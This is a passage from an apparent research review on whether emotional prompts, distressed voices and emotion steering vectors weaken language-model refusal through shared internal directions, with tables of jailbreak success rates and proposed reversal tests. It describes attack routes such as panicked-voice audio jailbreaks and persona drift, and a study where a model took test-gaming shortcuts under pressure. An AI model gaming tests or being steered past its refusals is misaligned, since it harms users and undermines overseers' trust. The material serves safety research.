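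The training barely helped against code obfuscation. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the attack's low readings on both directions, which leave the training little to amplify. By the same reasoning, persuasive rewrites probably keep at least one reading high, which would mean that most of them don't completely disguise the request. But the main comparison of attacks doesn't test this, because it leaves out persuasion, and the inference may not extend to emotional appeals, because most of Zeng and colleagues' techniques aren't emotional.

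### Steering vectors that weaken refusal by accident

The same internal directions complicate experiments that steer with emotion vectors. A vector can change refusal even if the concept it is meant to represent is unrelated to refusal, so a change in refusal doesn't show that the emotion caused it.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on six models. Adding the self-awareness vector to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 raised attack success from 4% to 42% on plain requests, with no jailbreak in the prompt. This effect was unusually large, as most changes on plain requests were under 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, the changes ranged from an increase of 57 points to a decrease of 50. Some went in unexpected directions, as when a vector for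 coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak.

Li and colleagues suspected that the vectors overlapped with the refusal direction. Any steering vector v splits into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it:

v = (v · r)r + v⊥

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If v has length 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 with r, adding it lowers the refusal reading by 2, whatever else it does. For each model, Li and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of every vector with its effect on attack success under one of the templates. In five of the six models, overlap accounted for between 85% and 91% of the variation in the effect. In the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, it accounted for 2%.

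They then removed the overlapping part and steered with v⊥ alone. In the five larger models, this reduced the effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25% on average, though the effect should have nearly vanished if overlap were the whole explanation. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the mean change under the same template fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The two results are compatible, because the amount of overlap can predict which vectors are dangerous even if most of the effect comes from other components that tend to accompany it.

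Li and colleagues suggest that the effect remains either because refusal depends on several directions, so removing one leaves the others, or because later layers turn a push perpendicular to the refusal direction into a change along it. Vectors for harmless purposes, such as producing well-formatted data, also raise jailbreak risk. *Steering Externalities* (2026) proposes that they do so by shifting the first few tokens of the answer away from refusal, a mechanism similar to the lexical mediation that Sun and colleagues describe.

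An emotion vector that lowers refusal could work in any of these ways. The happiness vector in LLaMA-2 is an obvious candidate, and *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a vector that mixes several concepts. But direct overlap can't explain much of the arousal effect in Llama 3.1-8B, because Sun and colleagues found the arousal axis nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in that model. Researchers could test for an indirect effect by steering along the arousal axis while holding activation along the refusal direction in later layers at its unsteered value. If the model then refused as often as it did without steering, the arousal axis would be working through the refusal direction.

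It may also be possible to separate the emotional effect from the safety effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* used optimisation to search for a harmful component within steering vectors and found that models could keep the intended behaviour without it. If an arousal vector with that component removed still made Llama's writing more intense but no longer changed its refusals, then the emotional intensity and the reduced refusal would have different internal causes.

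### The model's view of the user

Emotional appeals also give the model information about the person asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built vectors for how Llama 2 13B represents the user, for instance as selfish or altruistic. Without steering, the model answered 39% of harmful requests reworded to be less blatant. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised this to about 52%.

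They then fed the altered activations into a prompt that had the model describe the user's motives. With "selfish" subtracted, the model gave more innocent interpretations. For example, it explained a request for misinformation as material for a fictional thought experiment. This disguises the request by changing only its assumed purpose, and it could explain the ranking of styles in Panda and Rai's results.

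Ghandeharioun and colleagues placed four favourable descriptions of the user before requests, but only describing the user as curious significantly increased compliance. They speculate that the model treats users who praise themselves as less trustworthy. An appeal to sympathy may work better because it implies an innocent motive without stating it, but they did not test one.

The persona results may also involve the refusal direction. The "selfish" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with a refusal vector built in the same way, so subtracting it also subtracts much of the refusal vector. Part of that similarity comes from building every vector from answers to yes-or-no questions. Even the vectors for refusing and complying had a positive similarity. This shared format makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from a kinder view of the user.

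### Drift away from the assistant

An emotional conversation might instead change the role the model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models answer questions as 275 different characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction measures how closely the model keeps to its default assistant character.

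Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but fell in philosophical discussions about AI and in therapy-like conversations. Some of the lowest readings followed messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but hardly predicted how far the reading had moved since the previous turn. The drift therefore seems to be more a response to the latest message than a gradual build-up, and a single emotional message might be enough to cause it.

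Drift also made harmful answers more likely. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B answered an innocuous question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, which account for 15% to 27% of the variation. The role mattered too. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. A model that drifts towards the role of a gentle counsellor may therefore be no more likely to help with a crime.

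Lu and colleagues could also prevent the drift. Their method, activation capping, leaves the activation h alone when its reading along the axis is above a threshold τ and raises it to τ when it is below:

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length 1. With τ = 5, a reading of 3 becomes 5 and a reading of 7 stays at 7. On jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. In a separate conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3-70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

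That conversation comes close to testing the reversal claim, because the emotional prompts stayed in place while the internal shift was undone. But it is one case, and the harm was a bad response to a vulnerable person rather than compliance with a request the model would normally refuse. The 60% reduction was measured on role-play jailbreaks, which may contain no emotion. Steering towards the assistant end worked mostly by making models give harmless answers to the same questions, with only a slight rise in refusals in some models.

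The assistant axis may also be related to emotion. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with personality traits, "calm" and "methodical" lay near the assistant end, and "mercurial" and "bitter" lay near the other. A vector for high arousal could therefore weaken refusal by making the model less like its usual assistant, and a calm vector could do the reverse. Measuring the angle between the assistant axis and the arousal axis in one model would show how far the two explanations differ.

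## Whether emotional prompts move the same internal directions

Emotional text shifts a model's activations along affect-like directions. But in the two studies that measured refusal and compared activations on emotional and unemotional text requests, emotion mostly made models refuse more. The clearest case of emotional input both weakening refusal and shifting the internal measure of refusal comes from speech, where only the voice changed, not the words.

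### Gloomy prefixes

Sun and colleagues used their valence and arousal axes to measure prompts as well as to steer the model. They took 15 short sentences from earlier work on emotional prompting and placed them before the requests in their refusal test sets. Each sentence describes a misfortune, such as a ruined career, a missing sister or a house fire. The misfortunes are unrelated to the requests, so this is incidental emotion rather than an appeal.

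All the prefixes moved the activations towards unpleasantness and low arousal. The largest shift was −0.11 on valence and −0.07 on arousal, and it was accompanied by a 30% increase in refusal. This agrees with the steering results, where steering towards low arousal also increased refusal. The effect is in the wrong direction to explain jailbreaks, which have to lower refusal.

Sun and colleagues don't say which test set the 30% increase comes from, or whether it is relative or in percentage points. Either way, it can't describe harmful requests alone. Their three models already refused between 86.5% and 89.5% of HarmBench requests, so that rate could rise by at most 13.5 points, or 16% in relative terms. At least part of the increase must be over-refusal.

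Surprisingly, the prefixes about a house fire and a missing sister moved the model towards the low end of the arousal axis, which is defined mostly by sadness and disappointment, even though both events are alarming. How agitated a prompt sounds to a person is therefore a poor guide to where it will fall on this axis.

The refusal direction leans slightly the same way as the prefixes. Scaled to length 1, it has coordinates of −0.058 on valence and −0.021 on arousal. If both measurements apply to the same layer, the largest prefix shift would raise the refusal reading directly by

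(−0.11 × −0.058) + (−0.07 × −0.021) = 0.0064 + 0.0015 = 0.008

The shift has a length of 0.13, so only about 6% of it is movement towards refusal. If the emotional shift caused the extra refusals, later layers must have converted it into refusal. The prefixes may equally have changed something outside the valence–arousal plane.

Sun and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the prefix, pushing the activations back by +0.11 and +0.07, and checking whether refusal returned to normal. They also don't describe a comparison with neutral prefixes, so some of the shift may come from putting any irrelevant sentence before a request.

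### Distress in the user's message

Miao and colleagues used a better control. They gave each of 512 requests, half harmful and half harmless, a distressed opening and a matching calm one. In one pair, for example, the user's thoughts are racing in one version and calm in the other. Both versions therefore begin with a remark about the user's feelings, and only the feeling differs. The 48 pairs of openings range from physical symptoms of anxiety to distress that the user is holding back. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed openings 2.73 points higher than the calm ones on a five-point distress scale. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, they found none where the opening changed what the user was asking for.

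To find a refusal direction, Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell refused requests from answered ones using the activation just before the reply. They then measured how far distress moved each request along this direction, in units of the standard deviation across calm requests. Harmless requests moved towards refusal by 0.16 in Llama 3.1-8B and 0.21 in Qwen3-8B. Harmful requests hardly moved, shifting by −0.04 in Llama and +0.01 in Qwen.

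The models' answers followed the same pattern. Llama answered none of the 128 harmful test requests in either the calm or the distressed version, and Qwen answered only one, in its distressed version. On the 128 harmless requests, refusals rose from 22 in the calm version to 25 in the distressed version for Llama, and from 8 to 27 for Qwen.

Qwen's count of 27 refusals is probably too high. Miao and colleagues counted any response beginning with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, but a considerate reply to a distressed user may begin that way and then answer the question. When a judge sorted the same 128 responses by content, it found 110 answers, 10 replies that offered comfort without answering, and 8 explicit refusals, so at least nine of the 27 apparent refusals must have been answers. For Llama, both methods gave a count of 25. Miao and colleagues didn't sort the replies to the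 calm versions by content, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's rise is real.

The same ambiguity affects the internal measurement. Sun and colleagues treat "sorry" as one of the words that signal refusal, but people also say it to someone in distress. So a shift towards refusal in Qwen's activations could partly be a shift towards apologising.

Distress in a prompt can also lead a model to leave the request unanswered without refusing it. Miao and colleagues repeated the test with the distress written into the request instead of placed before it. Explicit refusals fell to 7 of 124 in Llama and 2 of 124 in Qwen, while replies that gave only comfort rose to 34 and 36. Pushing the activations away from refusal reduced these replies only to 33 and 31. They seem to come from a different process, perhaps the model treating the user's feelings as the main subject of the message.

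### How much of the effect passes through the shift

Miao and colleagues then tried to undo the internal shift without changing the distressed wording. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler components called features, and selected the 32 features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They used a separate half of the requests to calculate the average change that distress caused in these features, then subtracted that change just before the model replied.

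The controls subtracted changes of equal size in random features or along a random direction. Another comparison pushed against the refusal direction alone. The refusal rates in the table are averages over three sources of different sizes, so they differ slightly from the plain counts. The last column is a more sensitive measure, the change in how strongly Qwen favours refusing over complying in the first word of its reply.

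| Request | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals | Qwen first-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 18.23% | 5.73% | 0.00 |
| Distressed | 21.35% | 22.92% | 3.23 |
| Distressed, refusal-feature shift subtracted | 20.83% | 18.75% | 2.09 |
| Distressed, refusal direction only | 21.35% | 20.31% | 3.18 |
| Distressed, random features | 21.35% | 21.35% | 3.37 |
| Distressed, random direction | 21.35% | 22.92% | 3.40 |

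This can be worked as a mediation example, with refusal as the outcome. For Qwen:

whole effect of distress: 22.92 − 5.73 = 17.19 points

effect undone by the subtraction: 22.92 − 18.75 = 4.17 points

share undone: 4.17 / 17.19 = 24%

For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.52 / 3.12, or 17%, but this is very weak evidence because 0.52 points is a single request. Qwen's 4.17 points correspond to between four and eight requests. The random features also lowered Qwen's refusals by 1.57 points, and Qwen's share falls to 15% when measured relative to that control.

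The first-word score, which measures Qwen's tendency to open with refusal words, gives firmer evidence that the shift matters. Distress had raised the score by 3.23 points. The subtraction removed 1.14 of those points, or 35%, while both random controls raised the score slightly. Distress therefore increases this tendency partly by changing these features.

The 24% could understate the role of the refusal shift. The 32 features account for only 59% of the average movement along the refusal direction in Qwen and 30% in Llama. If the rest of the movement has a proportional effect, removing the entire movement would undo about 41% of the effect in Qwen. Miao and colleagues also subtracted the same average vector from every request, which will undo too little of the shift for some requests and too much for others.

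Much larger subtractions appear to work better, but Miao and colleagues warn against reading the amplified results as the share of the effect that these features mediate. In Qwen, subtracting ten times the estimated shift cut refusals of distressed requests to 7.29%, which would be a share of 91%. Refusals of calm requests hardly changed, and the gap between the two shrank from 17.19 points to 1.04. In Llama, subtracting twenty times the shift also cut refusals of distressed requests to 7.29%, but refusals of calm requests fell too, from 18.23% to 4.17%. The gap was 3.12 points both before and after, so the subtraction made Llama less likely to refuse in general and left the effect of distress intact.

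Even a complete reversal of this kind would be weak evidence about emotion, because the subtracted vector lies among refusal features. Miao and colleagues also subtracted the whole average difference between distressed and calm activations in Llama, apparently at the amplified strength. The refusal rate for distressed harmless requests fell to 1.56%, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58.4% to 24.1%, so the edit damaged much more than the response to distress.

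### The same words in a different voice

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) studied models that take spoken input directly. They synthesised speech for each harmful request in six styles of delivery, keeping the words the same, and played the recordings to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-Audio. After quality checks, 95 requests remained. On a separate set of 200 examples, they measured the model's activations along a refusal direction halfway through the network.

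| Delivery | Harmful answers out of 95 | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | +0.42 |
| Panicked | 38 | −0.31 |
| Angry | 35 | Not reported |
| Fast | 32 | −0.18 |
| Commanding | 29 | −0.24 |
| Whispered | 28 | Not reported |

Each count comes from one attempt per request, so repeated attempts don't inflate the results as they do in many jailbreak studies. The effect is far larger than that of the written stress stories, and the refusal reading moves in the direction a jailbreak requires.

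It is much less clear that emotion is responsible. Speeding up the voice worked almost as well as panic, and whispering raised the number of harmful answers from 4 to 28, though it is not an agitated way to speak. A simpler explanation is that safety training included few unusual voices of any kind. Qian and Li list this as a possible explanation, along with changes in what the model attends to and something like empathy. They treat their internal measurements as a source of hypotheses, not proof of a mechanism. Each style also changes several properties of the sound at once, the commanding voice belongs to a different speaker, and the model may still have misheard some words. Qian and Li also did not measure an emotion direction, so they cannot tell what caused the weakening of refusal that they observed.

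Emotional wording had a smaller effect than emotional delivery. When the requests included urgent, angry or authoritative phrases but were read in a flat voice, the model gave harmful answers to 11 of the 95. Qian and Li compare this with 44 for emotional delivery, but that figure counts a request as a success if any of the six recordings worked. The 38 for panicked delivery alone is a fairer comparison if the wording condition also had one attempt per request.

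The results suggest that the model may sometimes treat a distressed voice as a reason to help. Across the six recordings, requests about self-harm succeeded most often (10 of 15) and requests involving hate speech least often (4 of 14). Qian and Li suggest that the model takes distress as a sign of a crisis that calls for immediate assistance. The groups are small, but the pattern would fit distress acting as a reason to help better than it would fit a general mood, which should weaken refusal across all topics.

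Qian and Li also ran something close to a reversal test, using activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations in one run with activations from another. They patched one of 784 attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. They chose the head whose activity best combined two properties: it distinguished harmful answers from refusals, and it changed a lot between neutral and panicked speech. Restoring benign activations in that head made harmful answers less frequent on held-out examples. A half-strength replacement had an intermediate effect, and a random replacement had almost none.

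They give no figures for these changes, so it is unknown how much of the effect the head accounts for. They also selected the head for its connection to refusal, so restoring it would probably weaken many jailbreaks that involve no emotion.

### Large shifts with small effects

A prompt can move a model's activations a long way without changing its behaviour much. *Under Pressure* provides the clearest example. It gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks that no program could solve honestly. After a first attempt, the model received feedback in one of eight framings, from calm to threatening, and then a brief closing prompt, with 20 runs per framing. In the table, the shift is the distance between the average activation for that framing and the average for the calm one. A response counts as a shortcut if it used words associated with passing the tests by cheating.

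| Framing | Internal shift | Runs with shortcut wording |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 41.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Approval | 39.24 | 0 of 20 |
| Curiosity | 34.84 | 0 of 20 |
| Threat | 27.77 | 2 of 20 |
| Encouragement | 24.64 | 0 of 20 |
| Shame | 24.27 | 0 of 20 |
| Pressure | 24.13 | 11 of 20 |

The urgency framing produced the largest shift but only three shortcuts, while the pressure framing produced the smallest shift and the most shortcuts. Urgency and approval moved the model in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.957), although the urgency prompt describes an outage and the approval prompt describes an audience of senior managers.

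Unlike the other framings, the pressure framing tells the model that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. That permission is a likelier explanation for the 11 runs than emotion. The count may also be inflated, because the phrases treated as signs of cheating include "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in the pressure message. A model that merely repeated the message would be counted as having taken a shortcut. By a stricter measure, passing all the visible tests while failing hidden ones, there were three cases under pressure, one under approval and none under the other framings.

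The activations also come from the last token of the finished response, so a difference between framings could be a result of the model's behaviour rather than its cause.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) found a closer match between internal shifts and behaviour, though they tested reasoning rather than refusal. They rewrote 900 reasoning problems in six emotional tones while keeping every quantity the same. In four open-weight models, the emotional versions moved final-layer activations three to four times as far from the originals as versions rewritten back into a neutral tone. Disgust and fear caused the largest shifts and the largest average losses in accuracy, of 6.4 and 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for joy. These losses exceed those in most earlier accuracy studies, perhaps because Dokme and colleagues worked the emotion into the problem instead of adding a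 separate emotional sentence.

Dokme and colleagues average activations over the whole text, so much of the shift may only reflect the presence of emotional words. In another of their controls, rewrites full of unpleasant physical detail but without emotional words still lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so the drop may not be specific to emotion. They conclude that vivid content competes for the model's attention, which is a different mechanism from a state of disgust or fear.

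In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues used the set-up most like the background stories. They wrote 100 system prompts about situations with different levels of stress, had 20 people rate them, and found the direction along which the prompts' activations varied most. In two Llama 3 models, the deeper layers separated stressful prompts from relaxed ones, but the early layers did not. This supports the shift claim for stress in a system prompt. However, they derived the direction from the same prompts they then measured, and they took the measurements at the end of the prompt rather than before an answer to a harmful request. They also did not steer along the direction or test refusal.

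### Why stress stories have the opposite effect

Kuznetsov and colleagues found that stressful stories slightly increased harmful answers, which seems to contradict the increase in refusals that Sun and colleagues and Miao and colleagues observed. Part of the disagreement may come from the small number of harmful answers involved. Stress raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B by about 2.5 percentage points, which would be roughly three extra harmful answers in 128 requests. Miao and colleagues saw one. Llama answered none of Miao and colleagues' harmful requests in either version, although it had answered over 6% of the AdvBench requests with neutral text in the system prompt. Miao and colleagues' test was evidently much harder for an attacker, and it could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

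Both effects could also be real at once. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above 5. A harmless request that mentions a weapon scores 4, and a disguised harmful one scores 6. If distress raised every score by 2, the model would refuse both. But if distress made the scores less accurate, raising some by 2 and lowering others by 2, the model would refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not test their stories with harmless requests. Running the same stories before both kinds of request would show whether both effects occur.

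Differences in arousal might also reconcile the findings. The stories describe ambushes and hurricanes, and if they raise the arousal reading, they should weaken refusal, judging by Sun and colleagues' steering results. Sun and colleagues' own prefixes lowered the reading and strengthened refusal, which would fit the same rule. But nobody appears to have measured arousal for the stories, and the house-fire prefix shows that guessing it would be unreliable. The openings that Miao and colleagues used also describe agitation, such as racing thoughts and knotted stomachs, yet they moved harmless requests towards refusal in Llama, the model in which arousal steering weakened refusal most.

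Who is in distress may matter more. A user who reports severe anxiety gives the model a reason to be careful with that person. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, Llama explained how to write a fictional story resembling a deception when the user sounded calm, but refused and recommended a mental health professional when the user sounded distressed. A story in the system prompt gives no such reason for caution because it contains no information about the user's condition. This would explain why Miao and colleagues' results differ from those of Kuznetsov and colleagues, but not the results for Sun and colleagues' prefixes, which describe the model's misfortunes rather than the user's.

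### The missing reversal test

No published study appears to have taken a working emotional jailbreak, removed the shift it causes along an emotion direction without changing the prompt's wording, and checked whether the model refuses again. The closest studies each lack part of this test. Miao and colleagues reversed a refusal shift in cases of over-refusal, Qian and Li restored an attention head chosen for its link to refusal, and Lu and colleagues kept a model from drifting away from its assistant character.

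Rewriting an emotional prompt in neutral language changes the input, so it doesn't show which internal state was responsible for the prompt's effect. Dokme and colleagues restored a neutral tone to problems that models had gotten wrong because of emotional wording, and the models then got 70% of them right. Rewriting can also weaken refusal. When Miao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B restate distressed harmful requests neutrally before answering them, harmful answers rose from 0.52% to 7.81%. The calm versions of those requests had produced no harmful answers, so the absence of distress cannot explain the increase. The restatement itself must have made some of the requests look more acceptable. But in Panda and Rai's experiments, neutral restatement sharply reduced attack success.

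Besides the random control edits that any reversal needs, a proper test would include a calm version of the prompt that gives the same reason for complying. It would also need enough requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers in each condition. For the stress stories in Qwen3-8B, with rates of 3.77% and 1.25%, this comes to about 600 if the reversal removes the whole effect. If the emotional shift carries only a quarter of the effect, the number rises to about 13,000. With the panicked voice in Qwen2-Audio, where the rates were 40% and 4%, the corresponding numbers are about 17 and 440. Speech is therefore the most practical place to run the experiment, especially since the model's weights are open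 and the words can stay exactly the same.

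## How a prompt and a steering vector differ as interventions

Emotional prompts and emotion vectors can both change how often a model refuses. Without a reversal test, much of the case for a shared mechanism rests on this similarity, but different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a state through a series of moves, and located the part of its activations that stored the current state. When they overwrote the stored state, the model applied the next move to the new one 80% of the time. A steering vector built by a standard method produced the same target state 64% of the time, so the two edits looked similar in the model's output. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part that stored the state. The vector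 therefore did not write to the stored state directly, though Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have converted one edit into the other.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) also found a difference between prompts and vectors when it compared persona prompts with steering along an empathy direction. A cynical persona lowered empathy scores by as much as 0.74, but no persona moved the activation reading along that direction by more than 0.055. In Llama and Mistral models, steering moved the score and the reading together.

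| | Emotional prompt | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A chat window | The model's activations |
| Where it enters | Extra tokens, which affect later ones through attention | Chosen layers, often at every token |
| Strength | Varies from token to token | Set by the researcher |
| Resulting state | One that text produces | Possibly one that no text produces |
| Information added | Claims and reasons, true or false | None |
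| Can the model quote the cause? | Yes | No |

### Position, layer and size

A prompt's effect can be written in the same form as steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same reply through a model with and without an extra instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token i:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv at every token, whereas an instruction to be sycophantic changed Llama 3.2-3B's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

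A constant vector can therefore match an instruction's average effect while being far off at most tokens. Suppose an instruction shifts three tokens by 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and a vector shifts each of them by 2. The averages are equal, but the errors relative to the instruction's own shifts are 0.6, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.2. Adding no vector would give an error of 1. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise found that, at the layer where they added a constant vector, the steered activations resembled the prompted ones less than unsteered activations did. In later layers the error fell below 1, so the network had partly turned the vector's shift into something more like the prompt's effect.

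Steering can also be trained to imitate a prompt, with a separate strength for each token and an edit at every layer. From layer 10 onward, this produced activations closer to the prompted ones than a paraphrase of the prompt did. In Llama 3.1-8B, the trained steering scored 96.4 for expressing the intended trait, compared with 95.7 for the prompt and 30.2 for a standard difference-of-means vector at one layer, with equally coherent text. However, the emotion vectors in the refusal experiments were not trained to imitate prompts.

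Those vectors may also be too large. Shih and colleagues gave Llama examples of English words with Spanish translations, either correctly matched or shuffled, and used a vector to restore translation after the shuffled examples. The vector that worked was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. In Qwen, on a past-tense task, it was 77 times as long. At full size, the vectors had 82% (Llama) and 54% (Qwen) of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into the final token from the layer where the vector was added onward. When shrunk to the length of the typical difference, they had less than 2% of that effect.

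Copying the correct prompt's activation at that layer alone had almost no effect either. The prompt must have influenced the answer through other layers or positions too, which a single edit misses. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may be unusual.

Sun and colleagues' gloomy prefixes moved activations by at most 0.07 on the arousal axis, whereas steering lowered refusal sharply at a strength of 0.30. If the units are the same, the steering strength closest to the prefixes' effect on activations is 0.10, which lowered refusal by only four points.

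### How a refusal vector travels through the network

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which parts of a network carry the effect of a steering vector. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B along the refusal direction, both towards and away from refusal.

One study ran identical text through each model with and without the steering vector. For every connection between components, it estimated how far the steered value moved the next word from the unsteered choice towards the steered one. It then kept only the most important connections steered and reset the rest. Between 8% and 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections recovered almost none of it. In the two smaller models, vectors from three different training methods used largely the same connections, even though the vectors pointed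 in fairly different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42).

Attention scores earlier tokens for relevance and copies information, called values, from the tokens that score highly. Cheng and colleagues blocked the steering vector's influence on the scoring, the copying, and the feed-forward layers that process each token separately.

| Influence of the vector that they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
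|---|---|
| On attention scores | 8.8 points |
| On attention values, direct and indirect | 64.0 points |
| On attention values, direct only | 47.0 points |
| On feed-forward blocks, direct only | 45.2 points |

The vector mostly changes the information that attention copies, and depends little on changing which tokens it attends to. Freezing the attention scores did sometimes cause a noticeable loss, which reached 15 points for Llama on harmful requests.

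An emotional appeal has to enter the model's computation differently from a steering vector, because the appeal's words can influence the reply only if attention copies information from them. After that, the appeal and the vector could still use the same connections. Tracing the connections that carry a successful appeal's effect and measuring their overlap with those the refusal vector uses would show whether they do. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal vectors, at one layer per model, so an emotion vector might also use different connections.

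### Facts, reasons and a matched control

An emotional plea can add facts that change the right answer. Some caution is reasonable when a stranger asks how to get into a locked car, but if a child is trapped inside on a hot day, the best reply is to tell them to call the emergency services and break a window. A model that becomes more forthcoming in the second case may simply have understood the situation. Adding a fear vector doesn't change the situation described in the prompt, so the right answer stays the same.

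*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for Llama 3.1 8B) but did far worse at making the model imitate public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Imitating a particular person takes knowledge about them, which a prompt can call up by naming them.

To separate the facts from the emotion, a researcher needs to vary them independently. Suppose a model gives full help at these invented rates:

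| | Calm wording | Distressed wording |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency | 20% | 25% |
| Child in the car | 55% | 60% |

The distressed plea raises help by 40 points over the plain request, with 35 points coming from the emergency and 5 from the tone. If a fear vector also raises help on the plain request from 20% to 60%, it matches the plea's total effect, although the plea's emotional tone accounts for only 5 of those 40 points. The matched control for tone is the calm message that reports the same emergency.

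The same separation can be made in activations. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measured the average activation shift when a user merely pressed a model to change its answer, and separately the shift when the user supplied evidence. A study of emotional appeals could measure the shifts from distress and from facts in the same way. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticizes work on language models because it tends to mix framing with persuasion or changes of fact. When *The Paradox of Robustness* held facts and rules fixed, emotional narratives had almost no effect as measured by Cohen's h, while framing effects on people typically measure 0.3 to 0.8 on that scale. However, those decisions were rule-bound, and deciding whether to refuse a request leaves more to judgement.

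*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) directly compares an emotional prompt with a steering vector. Llama 3.1-8B answered questionnaires as 100 different people. In one condition, it first wrote about a time the person felt grateful. In another, it skipped the writing and Fan added a gratitude vector instead. The vector produced the same gratitude score as the writing at a strength of about 2.7, but at 2.5 it had already raised moral elevation, a related feeling, well above the level that writing produced.

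Fan repeated the loss-of-control writing experiment and included a condition with neither the writing nor a vector. Leaving out the writing raised fatigue scores as much as writing about a loss of control did. Without this condition, the rise would have been attributed to the vector. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the fatigue questions refer to recalling and describing an event. Fan's vectors also mixed emotion with the topic and wording of the writing task, so the study compares two ways of inducing a condition more than it isolates emotion.

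### Can the model tell what is influencing it?

A model can quote a plea in its prompt, question whether it is true, or remark that it is being pressured. A steering vector adds no text for the model to quote or question, but Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detect one anyway. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injected vectors for particular concepts and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

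A model can notice something odd without identifying its source. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials without a vector, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When given a separate option for manipulation by text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

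Emotion vectors seem no easier for models to report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models did not report injected pain as their own, even while the vector was active.

The difference also affects how well a model recovers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3-70B sometimes interrupted an off-topic answer to correct itself. It did this in 2–3% of answers when a vector steered it off topic, and in 7–13.5% when an off-topic opening was placed in its text without steering. About half of the corrections succeeded under steering, compared with about 95% without it. A model that starts to give in to a plea may similarly be more likely to correct itself than one under constant steering, though the experiment involved no harmful requests.

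### A single underlying belief?

Despite these differences, prompts and vectors might act on the same quantity. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both change how strongly a model believes that some concept applies, such as that it should answer as a certain persona. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the belief held before any evidence. Their formula is

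log(odds of the concept) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constant a sets how much steering counts, and γ sets how much the examples count. The fitted constant α, a symbol used elsewhere for steering strength, here makes each further example count for less.

If b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds with no examples and no steering are −6, a probability of 0.25%. Steering alone at m = 1 raises the probability to 1.8%, and sixteen examples alone raise it to 12%. Together they bring the log-odds to −6 + 2 + 4 = 0, a probability of 50%. Two interventions that look weak separately can therefore cause a sudden change when combined. Steering reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 36 to 16.

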